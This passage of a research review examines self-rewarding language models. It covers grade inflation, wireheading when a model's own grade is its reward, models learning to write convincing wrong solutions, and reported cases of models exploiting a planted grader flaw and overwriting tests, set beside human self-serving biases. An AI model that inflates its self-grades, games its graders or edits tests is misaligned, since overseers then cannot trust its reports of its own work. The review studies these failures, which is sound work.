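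Two details complicate the explanation. The algorithm averages *C* over all requests, so it softens every pair equally, not just the doubtful ones. In the first round, *C* averaged only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed pairs than to the original ones. *C* in that round measures agreement between the increase in log-probability since the starting model and the starting model's own log-probability. Answers that were already likely have less room to gain, so the low agreement may be partly an artifact. Llama 3 still improved in that round, which is hard to attribute to more reliable labels.

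Agreement between successive versions also measures only consistency, since two versions that share a false belief will agree on it. Wang and colleagues report that the rankings were right at most about 70% of the time even with the regularizer, and that pairing Llama 2 with an external reward model worked better than pairing it with its own previous version. They also prove that the plain loop converges, because each step can only lower the training loss. The labeling step lowers it by choosing whichever label the model already agrees with, so the proof, like Fu and colleagues', doesn't concern answer quality.

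### A judging prompt and a reward that disagree

A self-rewarding model can score its answers in at least two ways. It can judge them when prompted, and its DPO training also implies a reward for each answer. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked whether the two agree. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, for three rounds on pairs that it had judged when prompted.

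| Disagreement between the prompt and the DPO reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model had just trained on | 50.0% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| New pairs | 49.5% | 50.3% | 52.5% |

The two judges more likely disagreed on half the pairs because one of them was close to guessing. Two judges choosing at random would also disagree that often. On RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferences, the prompted judge was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The version of Mistral 7B that its developers had already trained to follow instructions was right about 60% of the time. These errors are noise rather than favoritism, but the next version still trains on them.

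Zhou and colleagues' remedy trains the model to bring its two preference estimates closer together. For each pair of answers, the model computes the probability that the first is better, once from the DPO reward and once from the judging prompt. The second probability is an average over four prompts, which combine two wordings with both orders of the answers. When either estimate gives one answer more than a 70% chance of being better, the training loss pulls the other estimate toward it, and a further term discourages both from settling at 50%. The model uses a pair for DPO only when both estimates favor the same answer. The researchers also subtract a penalty for length.

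On AlpacaEval 2.0, the instruction-trained Mistral 7B had these results against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Round | Win rate, plain self-rewarding | Same, corrected for length | Average length, plain self-rewarding | Corrected win rate with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 | 28.8% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 | 35.0% |

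Plain self-rewarding seems to improve the model in every round without the correction, but with it the gain peaks after one round and almost disappears by the third, as the answers nearly double in length. Yuan and colleagues did not apply such a correction to their win rates, so the same failure could be hidden in their results. The two starting scores differ by 1.5 points, so the smaller changes in the table may be noise.

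The plain Mistral 7B barely changed under prompted self-rewarding, going from 10.7% to 12.6% and back to 10.7% after the correction for length. Choosing pairs by the DPO reward brought it to 14.2%, an external reward model to 15.9%, and the remedy to 24.9%. This last gain is large for a model using its own judgments, and it seems to depend on several parts of the method. In five repeats of the last round, each with one part removed, the result fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Training the opinions to agree and filtering the pairs mattered most.

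The remedy beat the external reward model, which is surprising. The external model had learned from other models' answers, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may have judged this model's own answers less well. When the two opinions agreed on a RewardBench pair, they were also right more often than either opinion alone. This could stop being true if both opinions come to share a preference, which the training encourages, and the average length of answers under the remedy did grow from 953 to 1,941 despite the length penalty.

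### Rising self-scores, flat accuracy

Unlike these two studies, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the grades that successive versions of a model gave their own answers. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The model wrote solutions, judged without a reference answer whether they were correct, and trained on the verdicts with DPO.

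| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions the model approves | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Solutions that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

Before training, the model approved about 65% of its wrong solutions. After training, it approved 93.8% of all its solutions, but only 20.2% were right, so it must have approved at least 92% of the wrong ones. Over five rounds with three random seeds, approval stayed near 90%, while accuracy on a smaller test set of 128 problems changed by 2.4 points, less than the variation between runs. The gap between approval and accuracy grew quickly, then stopped growing because almost every solution already passed.

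A control experiment shows that the judge's verdicts caused the rise in approval. The researchers kept the same data and algorithm but chose the winners by whether the final answer was correct. Approval then hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. When the judge chose the winners, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

The starting accuracy is very low for these problems. Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 scored 78% on them before any self-rewarding. This low accuracy gave the judge an unusual number of wrong solutions to approve, so the gap would probably be smaller in a model that solves most of the problems. The gap was also smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which approved only 13% of its own wrong solutions at the start and so had fewer mistaken approvals to reinforce.

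This gap is score inflation, but the model may not be favoring its own work. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that judges from other model families also mistook wrong solutions for correct ones. Training seems to have taught the model to write wrong solutions that look right to language models in general.

### Scores that rise together and then separate

Self-scores and accuracy can rise together for a long time before they diverge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator answers questions about a solution, and its answers determine the reward. When a model served as its own evaluator, its reasoning accuracy improved considerably at first. When training continued far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

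They attribute the late gains in reward to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. The model had found ways of writing that drew favorable replies from the evaluator without solving the problem. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but knowing when to stop required tracking accuracy with an answer key. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to as few as 1% of the problems also prevented the collapse.

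*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) also found growing generosity in reinforcement learning on a model's own reward estimates. Reward errors accumulated during training and increasingly came from rewarding wrong answers rather than failing to reward right ones. When the study varied the mix of these two errors while holding their total constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm.

In a small example, a model writes four answers, one of them right, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the four. If the judge marks all four wrong, including the right one, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. If the judge instead marks the right answer and one wrong answer as correct, the average is 0.5, and training reinforces both equally. The researchers recommend keeping reward estimates independent of the model's confidence in an answer. Otherwise, confident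 answers get higher rewards, which make the model more confident, as in Fu and colleagues' loop.

A decline in accuracy isn't by itself a sign of a biased self-judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a program graded the code that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for competition problems. The share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The basic training method was enough to cause this collapse, even though the reward was an unbiased test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also concludes that training dynamics alone can make a self-training model worse.

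When the code model collapsed, its reward collapsed too, so a developer watching the reward would have seen the failure. But a self-judging model's reward can keep rising as the model collapses. Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores for their Llama 3, so their results don't show whether its reward collapsed or kept rising.

### How many rounds, and how much evidence

| Experiment | Model | Rounds | Self-scores | External scores |
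|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 2 after M1 | Not reported by round | Chat win rate up, some benchmarks down |
| Wu and colleagues, meta-rewarding | Llama 3 8B | 4 | Up from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, on fixed answers | Win rate up from 22.9% to 39.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 3 | 5 | Not reported | Up for one round, then down to 68.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, plain loop | Llama 2 | 2 | Not reported | Down from 49.4% to 40.1% |
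| Zhou and colleagues, plain loop | Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 3 | Not reported | Up, then almost back to the start |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | Qwen 4B | 5 | Up, then level near 90% | Flat |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Model as its own evaluator | One long run | Up throughout | Up, then a collapse |

Only three of these seven results track both kinds of score. Meta-rewarding comes closest to a case in which both rise to the end, but its judge was scoring fixed answers, so the rise in its scores shows only that it became more generous. The longest loop of separate rounds had five rounds. Except for Llama 2 70B, which went through two rounds, the models whose size appears in the table have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They are weak judges compared with current leading models, whose loops might go wrong later, not at all, or in ways that are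 harder to detect.

None of the experiments shows that favoritism grows. Showing this would require each version of a model to judge other models' answers as well as its own. Suppose a model's inflation rises from 0.3 to 1.0 points on its own answers over four rounds, and from 0.2 to 0.9 on a fixed set of other models' answers. The model has become a much more lenient judge, but the extra credit it gives its own work is still 0.1. If its inflation on the other models' answers had stayed at 0.2, that extra credit would have grown from 0.1 to 0.8, meaning that training had increased its favoritism. The test would take little extra work, since the training loop already saves every version of the model and the other models' answers need external scores only once.

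## When a model's own grade is its reward

In most of the loops covered so far, a judge's scores decide which answers a model learns from. In a more direct setup, the model writes an answer, grades it, and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting trained two small models this way in 2025 to see whether the models would learn to wirehead by inflating their own grades.

### Training the grade along with the answer

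Yuan and colleagues used DPO only on pairs of answers. Training did not act directly on the text of the scores, and an extra point for every answer cancelled out in the ranking. Africa and Ting's training acts on both the answer and the grade. They used REINFORCE, an early and simple form of reinforcement learning that compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards:

advantage = reward − running average

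Training makes everything the model just wrote more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose grades run from 0 to 1 and have recently averaged 0.7. The model writes a poor summary and gives it a 1. The advantage is 0.3, so both the poor summary and the perfect grade become more probable. Next the model writes a good summary and gives it a 0.5. The advantage is about −0.2, so the good summary and the modest grade become less probable. The summaries' real quality affects neither update.

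A grade above the average produces a positive advantage, so grades tend to climb until nearly all of them are 1. The advantage is then close to 0, and the model learns almost nothing more. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand that its grade is its reward, as long as it sometimes gives itself a high grade.

The reward in *RLSR* also came from the model's judgment, but a frozen copy of the model judged the solutions, so the model could raise its reward only by changing them. The software agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) have even less room to inflate their rewards. Each agent compares two of its attempts that have already passed all the tests, and it can't declare both the winner. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked these verdicts against those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on 200 comparisons. Agreement was modest, generally 0.6 to 0.7, where 1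 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. It slipped somewhat late in training, but the agents kept improving.

### Why a perfect grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is the best strategy under three assumptions:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some action earns an expected reward of 1 whatever the quality of the work. Here that action is writing a perfect grade.
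- Honest work earns an expected reward of at most *r*, which is less than 1.
- The model can take the wireheading action in every situation.

The proof covers tasks with many steps, in which each later reward counts for less by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. It compares two totals:

1. A model that wireheads at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Nothing can earn more, because no single reward exceeds 1.
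2. A model that works honestly for one step and then follows the best possible strategy earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
3. The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r.

If honest work earns at most 0.2, a single honest step lowers the total reward by at least 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the total is 10 without that step and at most 9.2 with it. The minimum loss does not depend on γ.

In the experiment, each round's reward affects only that round's update, so γ is effectively 0 and the result reduces to 1 > *r*. The assumptions therefore matter more than the algebra. The second assumption fails wherever a model can be certain of a right answer. For example, a model that correctly adds 3 and 4 can honestly report a 1, so it gains nothing by wireheading.

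The proof also doesn't determine how good the model's answers will be. A perfect grade of 1 earns the same reward after a good summary as after nonsense, so a model that does excellent work and always reports a 1 is also following an optimal strategy. The assumptions imply inflated grades whenever the work deserves less than a 1, but they don't imply a drop in accuracy.

### What happened in 500 rounds

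Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In each run, the model gave one response per round for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples five times.

The researchers compared three conditions. The table gives approximate results for summaries, where the external score was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The paper calls the external score "accuracy" on all three tasks.

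| Condition | What the model writes | Reward | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward | Answer | External score | Reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
| Grade ignored | Answer and grade | External score | Grades 0.55 above accuracy |
| Grade as reward | Answer and grade | The grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05, inflation about 0.92 |

The last two conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade sets the reward. The extra inflation in the last condition therefore comes from tying the reward to the grade, not from asking a model to grade itself. When the grade was ignored, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was near zero or negative.

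Africa and Ting describe the accuracy of 0.05 as stagnation, which suggests that the summaries did not improve, while the model with the external reward did better. They also write that Llama mostly abandoned the task. Either way, its reward was close to perfect, but its summaries shared almost no wording with the references.

Using the model's own grade as its reward inflated grades on film reviews by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarizing give a model more to gain from a perfect grade early in training, because its expected reward for honest work is lower. The limits of the scale could produce the same pattern, since a grade can't exceed 1 and inflation therefore can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. If a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly and gives itself a perfect grade every time, its inflation is 0.20, even though its grading is as indiscriminate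 as that of the model writing summaries.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting conclude that a capable enough model may treat wireheading and real work as additive sources of reward. But in this condition, correct arithmetic increased the reward only if the model also graded its correct answers higher, which could have happened early on, while the grades still varied. Mistral may also have been able to do much of the arithmetic before training, and a reward that ignores correctness puts little pressure on a model to lose a skill.

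### How much of the inflation comes from the scale

ROUGE gives low scores even to good summaries. Suppose the reference is "The council approved a new bridge on Monday", and a model writes "City leaders backed plans for another river crossing". The summary is reasonable, but it shares no words with the reference, so a simple word-overlap score is 0. A one-sentence summary also loses points if the reference is longer and covers more of the article. In Africa and Ting's experiment, even the model trained on ROUGE scored only about 0.20.

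A model might reasonably grade a decent summary of its own at 0.75. If the summary's ROUGE score is 0.20, that grade counts as inflated by 0.55, the same inflation the researchers found when the grade was ignored. They call this baseline overconfidence, but it could also come from the difference between the two scales. Inflation was near zero on arithmetic and film reviews, where a correct answer gets an external score of 1. This result fits the scale explanation at least as well, but it also fits overconfidence that appears only when quality is hard to define, so the experiment can't separate the two.

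Both conditions use ROUGE, so the scale can't explain why inflation was about 0.37 higher when the grade was the reward. If the summaries in the grade-ignored condition also scored about 0.20, then roughly 0.20 of the difference came from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries. This is strong evidence that rewarding a model with its own grade makes it grade less accurately, but 0.92 overstates how far its grades were from a reasonable opinion of its work.

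The scale also affects how the proof applies. On ROUGE, honest work scores about 0.20, so a perfect grade gains 0.80. But the model gets no ROUGE scores when its own grade is the reward, and an honest grade might be 0.75, in which case writing a 1 would gain only 0.25. Having people grade a sample of the summaries from each condition on the models' scale would show how much the models overrated their work.

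The grade-ignored condition, which the paper calls "Honest", doesn't train honesty either. The external score rewards the whole response, including the grade, so if a good summary comes with an inflated grade, training makes both more probable. The condition removes the reward for high grades without adding one for accurate grades, so the model probably keeps grading much as it did before training.

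Training can also reward a model for evaluating itself accurately. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), researchers trained models to match an outside judge's scores, and about 160 distinct examples noticeably improved the models' self-evaluations. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), agents were trained using their evaluations of their own actions as rewards, along with a separate reward for making those evaluations accurate. Without the separate reward, the evaluations were slightly less accurate and the agents less successful, but the agents still did better than with a standard reinforcement learning method. A model's own evaluations can therefore be useful rewards even when accuracy isn't rewarded separately.

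### Whether training finds the perfect grade

The proof identifies the best strategy, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes at least occasionally. Suppose a model writes a perfect grade with probability *p* and otherwise gives grades that average *g*. If a single adjustable number controls *p*, the average push toward perfect grades is proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (1 − g)

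With *p* at 0.2 and *g* at 0.6, the push is 0.064. If the model writes a perfect grade only once in a thousand responses, the push is 0.0004, about 160 times weaker. A model that starts out as a strict grader might show no wireheading after 500 rounds, even though wireheading would be optimal for it too.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty graders and describe an experiment in which a model learned to exploit its grader. Researchers planted a flaw in a program that graded arithmetic tasks so that it rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. The model didn't exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. Across these tests, the loss in accuracy rose with the product of the advantage a flaw gave and how often the model triggered it at the start.

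By this measure, a perfect self-grade is very easy to find. It works every time and takes the same few characters for every task, whereas a good summary needs different words for each article. Five hundred responses can therefore be enough to teach a model to write perfect grades but too few to teach it to summarize. The model also grades summaries generously in the grade-ignored condition, which makes perfect grades even easier to find. Even if part of that measured inflation comes from ROUGE, high starting grades mean that perfect ones probably come up often.

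Exploits that take more work are less common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded their code. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Llama 3.1 8B cheated little or not at all, even after training on examples that included a few cases of cheating. The same model quickly learned to write perfect grades in Africa and Ting's experiment, so whether it cheats seems to depend heavily on how easy the exploit is.

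### Larger models and later tests

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model. Gupta and Joshi found that models in this field rarely exceed 32 billion parameters and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Africa and Ting write that leading models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly.

A perfect grade gives any model the maximum reward, so size alone doesn't change the incentive to wirehead. But a more capable model gains less from wireheading on tasks it does well. If its honest reward is already 0.9 out of 1, wireheading adds at most 0.1. On tasks that are still too hard for it, the gain is as large as before.

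*More Convincing, Not More Correct* is the closest later test. It used DPO to train small Qwen models on their own verdicts. Their starting accuracy was low by design, because they had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. The table shows the gap between approval and accuracy after training next to the largest possible gap, which is 1 minus the starting accuracy if training leaves accuracy unchanged.

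| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school math without reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B, school math without reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B, school math with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B, questions that test truthfulness | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

On a smaller set of problems, the gap without reasoning was between 0.53 and 0.64 for models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so greater size did little to reduce the gap when accuracy was low. If the pattern holds for leading models, they would inflate their grades mostly on tasks they can't yet do reliably.

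As described earlier, these models won more approval by writing more convincing wrong solutions. The 4-billion-parameter judge, as it was before training, approved 89% of the wrong solutions written afterwards, compared with 65% of those written beforehand. When training acts directly on the grade, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, the answer doesn't need to be convincing. That failure is easy to detect by comparing the grades with outside evidence, whereas convincing errors can also fool other judges.

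A model's grades can become inflated even when the model doesn't grade itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a separate judge supplied the reward, and in one case the share of answers it accepted on 200 problems outside the training set rose from 57% to 91%. No pairing of model and judge clearly improved accuracy on those problems when the model gave its most likely answer, though the test was too small to rule out modest gains. Accuracy fell with weaker judges.

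Training on self-judgments can also work well. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using different judges. On four benchmarks of medical, scientific and research questions, the model did about as well when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it, including one with 30 billion parameters. Like the gains in *RLSR*, this result is compatible with Africa and Ting's, because their experiment tested what happens when a higher grade is itself the goal.

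Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades when the grades don't affect the reward, for instance to influence whether developers release them. Their experiment doesn't test this. They did measure inflation when the reward ignored the grade, but that isn't evidence of such a goal, since ROUGE and ordinary overconfidence can explain it.

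## Human self-serving biases and how far the comparison holds

Africa and Ting's models learned to give themselves perfect grades because training rewarded high grades, and learning this doesn't require any wish to look good. Researchers still describe this kind of behavior with terms from human psychology, such as "overconfidence", "self-enhancement" and "narcissism". People have well-documented biases that resemble the model findings, but psychologists have argued for decades about what causes the human biases, so the resemblance doesn't by itself explain a model's behavior.

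### What people overrate

The self-serving bias originally referred to people's tendency to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, give the example of drivers who blame accidents on the weather or other drivers but credit a narrow escape to their own skill. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, add that people see the causes of good events as more lasting and more general than the causes of bad ones. A student who passes an exam may think "I'm clever", which would help in any exam, while one who fails may think "that test was unfair". Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* cites a 2020 analysis of 69 studies that found the bias to be moderate in size and dependent on conditions. It is weaker in East Asian samples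 than in Western ones, and weaker in people who are depressed or have low self-esteem.

The better-than-average effect is people's tendency to rate their own traits and abilities above those of an average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 articles covering 965,307 people. Five studies supplied 95% of those people, so the researchers used a method that keeps large studies from dominating the average. The effect size was 0.78, meaning that the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the average person was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 78% of people rate themselves above average. In one survey of faculty at the University of Nebraska, 94% rated themselves above-average teachers.

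The biases look smaller in research on whether depressed people judge more realistically than others. Moore and Fresco (2012) combined 75 such studies with 7,305 participants and found a positive bias of 0.29 standard deviations in people without depression and 0.14 in people with it. The two analyses measure different things, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

People also judge fairness in their own favor. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for that worker, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71, and $30.29 is almost exactly halfway between that and $25, which would give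 both workers the same total. Both amounts are defensible, but people favored the one that benefited them in their imagined role.

Babcock and colleagues studied the same bias in a simulated lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They paired 98 business students as plaintiffs and defendants and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. The students then predicted how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for accuracy. In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average. The actual award was $30,560. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle, although every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) likewise found that the size of negotiators' biases strongly predicted the length of simulated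 strikes.

Two other human biases concern past decisions. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one started it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students chose which division of a company should receive research money, then learned that it had done badly. They gave that division more money in the next round than students who hadn't made the first choice. Choice-supportive bias means remembering the options one chose more favorably than those one rejected.

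People tend to prefer what is easy to process. For example, they are more likely to believe a statement if they have heard it before. This bias doesn't depend on who made the statement, but it can favor people's own ideas, which are usually familiar to them.

### Motive or ordinary information processing

Psychologists have proposed two kinds of explanation for these biases. According to motive explanations, people judge in their own favor because they want to think well of themselves or want others to. According to information-processing explanations, the favorable judgment is a by-product of what people know, expect and pay attention to. In 1975, Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued that ordinary information processing could account for much of the evidence that people explain their successes and failures in self-serving ways.

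They argue that people who expect to succeed can reasonably attribute success to their ability, since their ability is why they expected it, and look for another explanation when they fail. Forsyth and Schlenker (1977), in *Attributing the causes of group performance*, note that an earlier version of this idea implies that people who expect to fail would blame themselves for failure and credit circumstances for success.

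Some evidence suggests that expectations contribute to self-serving bias. Several early studies found that men were more self-serving than women, but the tasks included games such as darts, at which men probably expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed the stronger bias. Expectations can't easily explain another experiment, in which researchers told some people that a test was well validated and others that it was new and unproven. People were more self-serving about the validated test. The description changed how much they could infer about themselves from the result, but probably not how well they expected to do.

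Zell and colleagues review similar attempts to separate the causes of the better-than-average effect:

| What the researchers did | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some people negative feedback about their intelligence | They rated themselves further above average | Motive |
| Occupied people's attention while they rated themselves | The effect remained | Motive, or a habit of answering "better than average" |
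| Gave the "average person" the same ratings that people had given themselves | People still rated themselves higher | Motive, or the same habit |
| Asked about rare skills, such as juggling | People rated themselves below average | Information: people think about their own ability and neglect other people's |
| Asked how the average person compares with oneself, instead of the reverse | The effect shrank | Information: people focus on whoever the question is about |
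| Asked people to rate randomly selected strangers | They rated the strangers above average too | Information: individuals seem better than groups |

None of these results settles the dispute. For instance, people who receive negative feedback may be defending a confidently held belief rather than their self-esteem. The information-processing explanations also don't explain all of the effect, which persists when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales.

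A wish to impress others explains part of the bias, but probably not all of it. Shepperd and colleagues describe a study in which people claimed more credit for a group's success in private than when the group would see their claims. This suggests that they feared looking boastful, and that the bias doesn't need an audience. People are also willing to bet money that they will outperform others, so they seem to believe their own ratings. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception evolved because people persuade others better when they believe their own exaggerations. Both that theory and the information-processing account predict sincere overconfidence, so the bets don't favor either explanation.

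The lawsuit experiments show how a motive can influence people through ordinary reasoning. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes an earlier version in which some people learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the case, and others only after reading it and predicting the award. Both groups wanted to win once bargaining began, but only the first had read the evidence with a side to favor. Babcock and colleagues report that this experiment showed the bias itself causes negotiations to fail. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

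The 1997 experiment supports the same conclusion. In the other 23 pairs, the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The gap between predictions fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The students still stood to gain from winning, but this no longer distorted their predictions once they had considered the evidence against them. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, and they expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe this as a general blind spot and argue that the wish to think well of oneself is only part of its cause.

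Shepperd and colleagues consider motive and information processing compatible explanations of self-serving bias. They describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. The second question requires much more evidence. People may then search for evidence sincerely and reason soundly, but their motive has already determined which standard they apply. Shepperd and colleagues can think of no explanation except motivation for the two standards.

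### Comparing the effects one by one

| Human bias | Closest model finding | What they share | What doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for success, excuses for failure | Score inflation | A favorable account of one's own results | People explain their results, while the models only score them |
| Better-than-average effect | Self-preference | Ranking oneself too high among others | Nearly all human groups favor themselves, while many models favor other models' answers |
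| Self-serving fairness | Leniency on subjective grading criteria | Vague standards leave more room for bias | Litigants gain from a favorable verdict, while most judge models gain nothing |
| Escalation and choice-supportive bias | Self-attribution bias | The same act seems better to whoever did it | People remember their decisions and may have to defend them |
| Preference for what is easy to process | Preference for low-perplexity text | Familiar material gets higher ratings | A model writes and judges with the same probabilities |

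The first pair is the weakest match, although its human bias is the best known. A closer comparison would ask a model why its own code failed a test, then ask the same about another model's code. A self-serving model would blame the test or the instructions more often when the code was its own.

The better-than-average effect is a closer match, and researchers in both fields have had to separate favoritism from ignorance. People who score in the bottom quarter on a test tend to place themselves well above the middle. If they had no idea how they had done, they would guess the middle on average, which would already be an overestimate, so only the excess above the middle needs another explanation. Roytburg and colleagues made a similar correction when they subtracted the votes that judges gave to another model's wrong answers.

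The direction of the bias is less consistent in models than in people. Yang and colleagues found that about as many judges favored other models' answers as favored their own. Moore and Fresco found a positive bias even in depressed people, and Shepperd and colleagues report that people with negative self-views generally show a weaker self-serving bias, not a reversed one. A shared need for self-esteem could explain this consistency in people. Models differ in training data, writing style and skill, so there is less reason to expect them all to err in the same direction.

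The effects of familiarity and ease of processing are similar in humans and language models. Both people and models can favor their own work without knowing it is theirs. But people often write tangled drafts, so their own sentences aren't necessarily the easiest for them to read, while a model's text is almost always predictable to that model. Writing and judging are therefore more closely linked in models, and familiarity may favor a model's own work more strongly than the human effect suggests.

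Experiments on judging after acting have a similar design to experiments on commitment. Staw compared people who had made the first decision with people who hadn't, and Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same code inside and outside the model's own turn. Landeo (2009), in *Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation*, is a closer human parallel in some ways, because it concerns beliefs and not spending. She measured litigants' beliefs before they had a role and again after they had committed to a choice in bargaining. Their background beliefs shifted in ways that suggest choices shape beliefs as well as the reverse.

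Differences in memory make the comparison less exact. *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 1979) reports five experiments on joint work, with participants including 37 married couples. It found that people recall their own contributions more easily, which can lead them to claim too much credit. A model that rates its code in a fresh context has no memory of writing it. The previous-turn format restores part of the missing memory, because the request and the answer are still in the conversation.

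Escalation also involves action. Staw's students kept funding a failing division, whereas Khullar and colleagues only asked models for ratings. To test for escalation, researchers could give an agent a failing plan halfway through a task, presented either as its own earlier work or as another agent's, and measure how long it sticks with the plan.

### Imitation of human writing

Models learn from text that people wrote, so a model could reproduce human self-serving behavior without the causes that produce it in people. Imitation would explain some results better than others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, for example, a "your own" label raised ratings whether or not the label was true. A model imitating people who speak well of their own work would do this because it would respond to the word "own".

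Imitation is a weaker explanation for the effect of position. People in written conversations usually stand by what they have just said. A model that copied this habit should defend any text in its own turn, but Khullar and colleagues found that judges became much more lenient mainly toward code they had written themselves. Tsui's explanation of the blind spot does point to learned habits, but ones learned from the examples used to train assistants, not from the human text used in pretraining.

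Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would help separate these sources. If the base model already has the bias, human text is a likely source. If the bias appears only after post-training, the assistant examples or the preference training are more likely causes. But bias in the base model would be hard to attribute to human text, because the model's familiarity with its own wording could also cause it.

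### What the analogy adds

An analogy with people is useful if it predicts something that a simpler account doesn't. If a judge's score is just the quality of the text plus an error that depends on features such as length and familiarity, the same text should get about the same score wherever it appears. People tend to defend what they have committed to, which suggests that the score will rise once the judge has produced the text itself. Khullar and colleagues found this in code. The analogy was useful here, but the result doesn't show that models have anything like a need to justify themselves, since a richer statistical account could include the surrounding conversation among the features that affect the score.

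The motive explanation makes more specific predictions, which researchers could test on models:

- The bias should grow when the result reflects more on the judge, as it did when people thought a test was well validated.
- It should grow after criticism of the judge's ability.
- It should shrink when others can check the claim. Forsyth and Schlenker note that people's self-favoring accounts weaken when observers could refute them or later events could disprove them.

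To test the last prediction, researchers could ask a model to rate its own patches and, in half of the cases, tell it that tests will run afterwards. They would need to do the same with another model's patches, because the warning might make the model stricter about all code. If the warning lowered only the ratings of its own patches, the result would resemble human concern about reputation, but the experiment wouldn't show whether the model had that concern or was imitating it.

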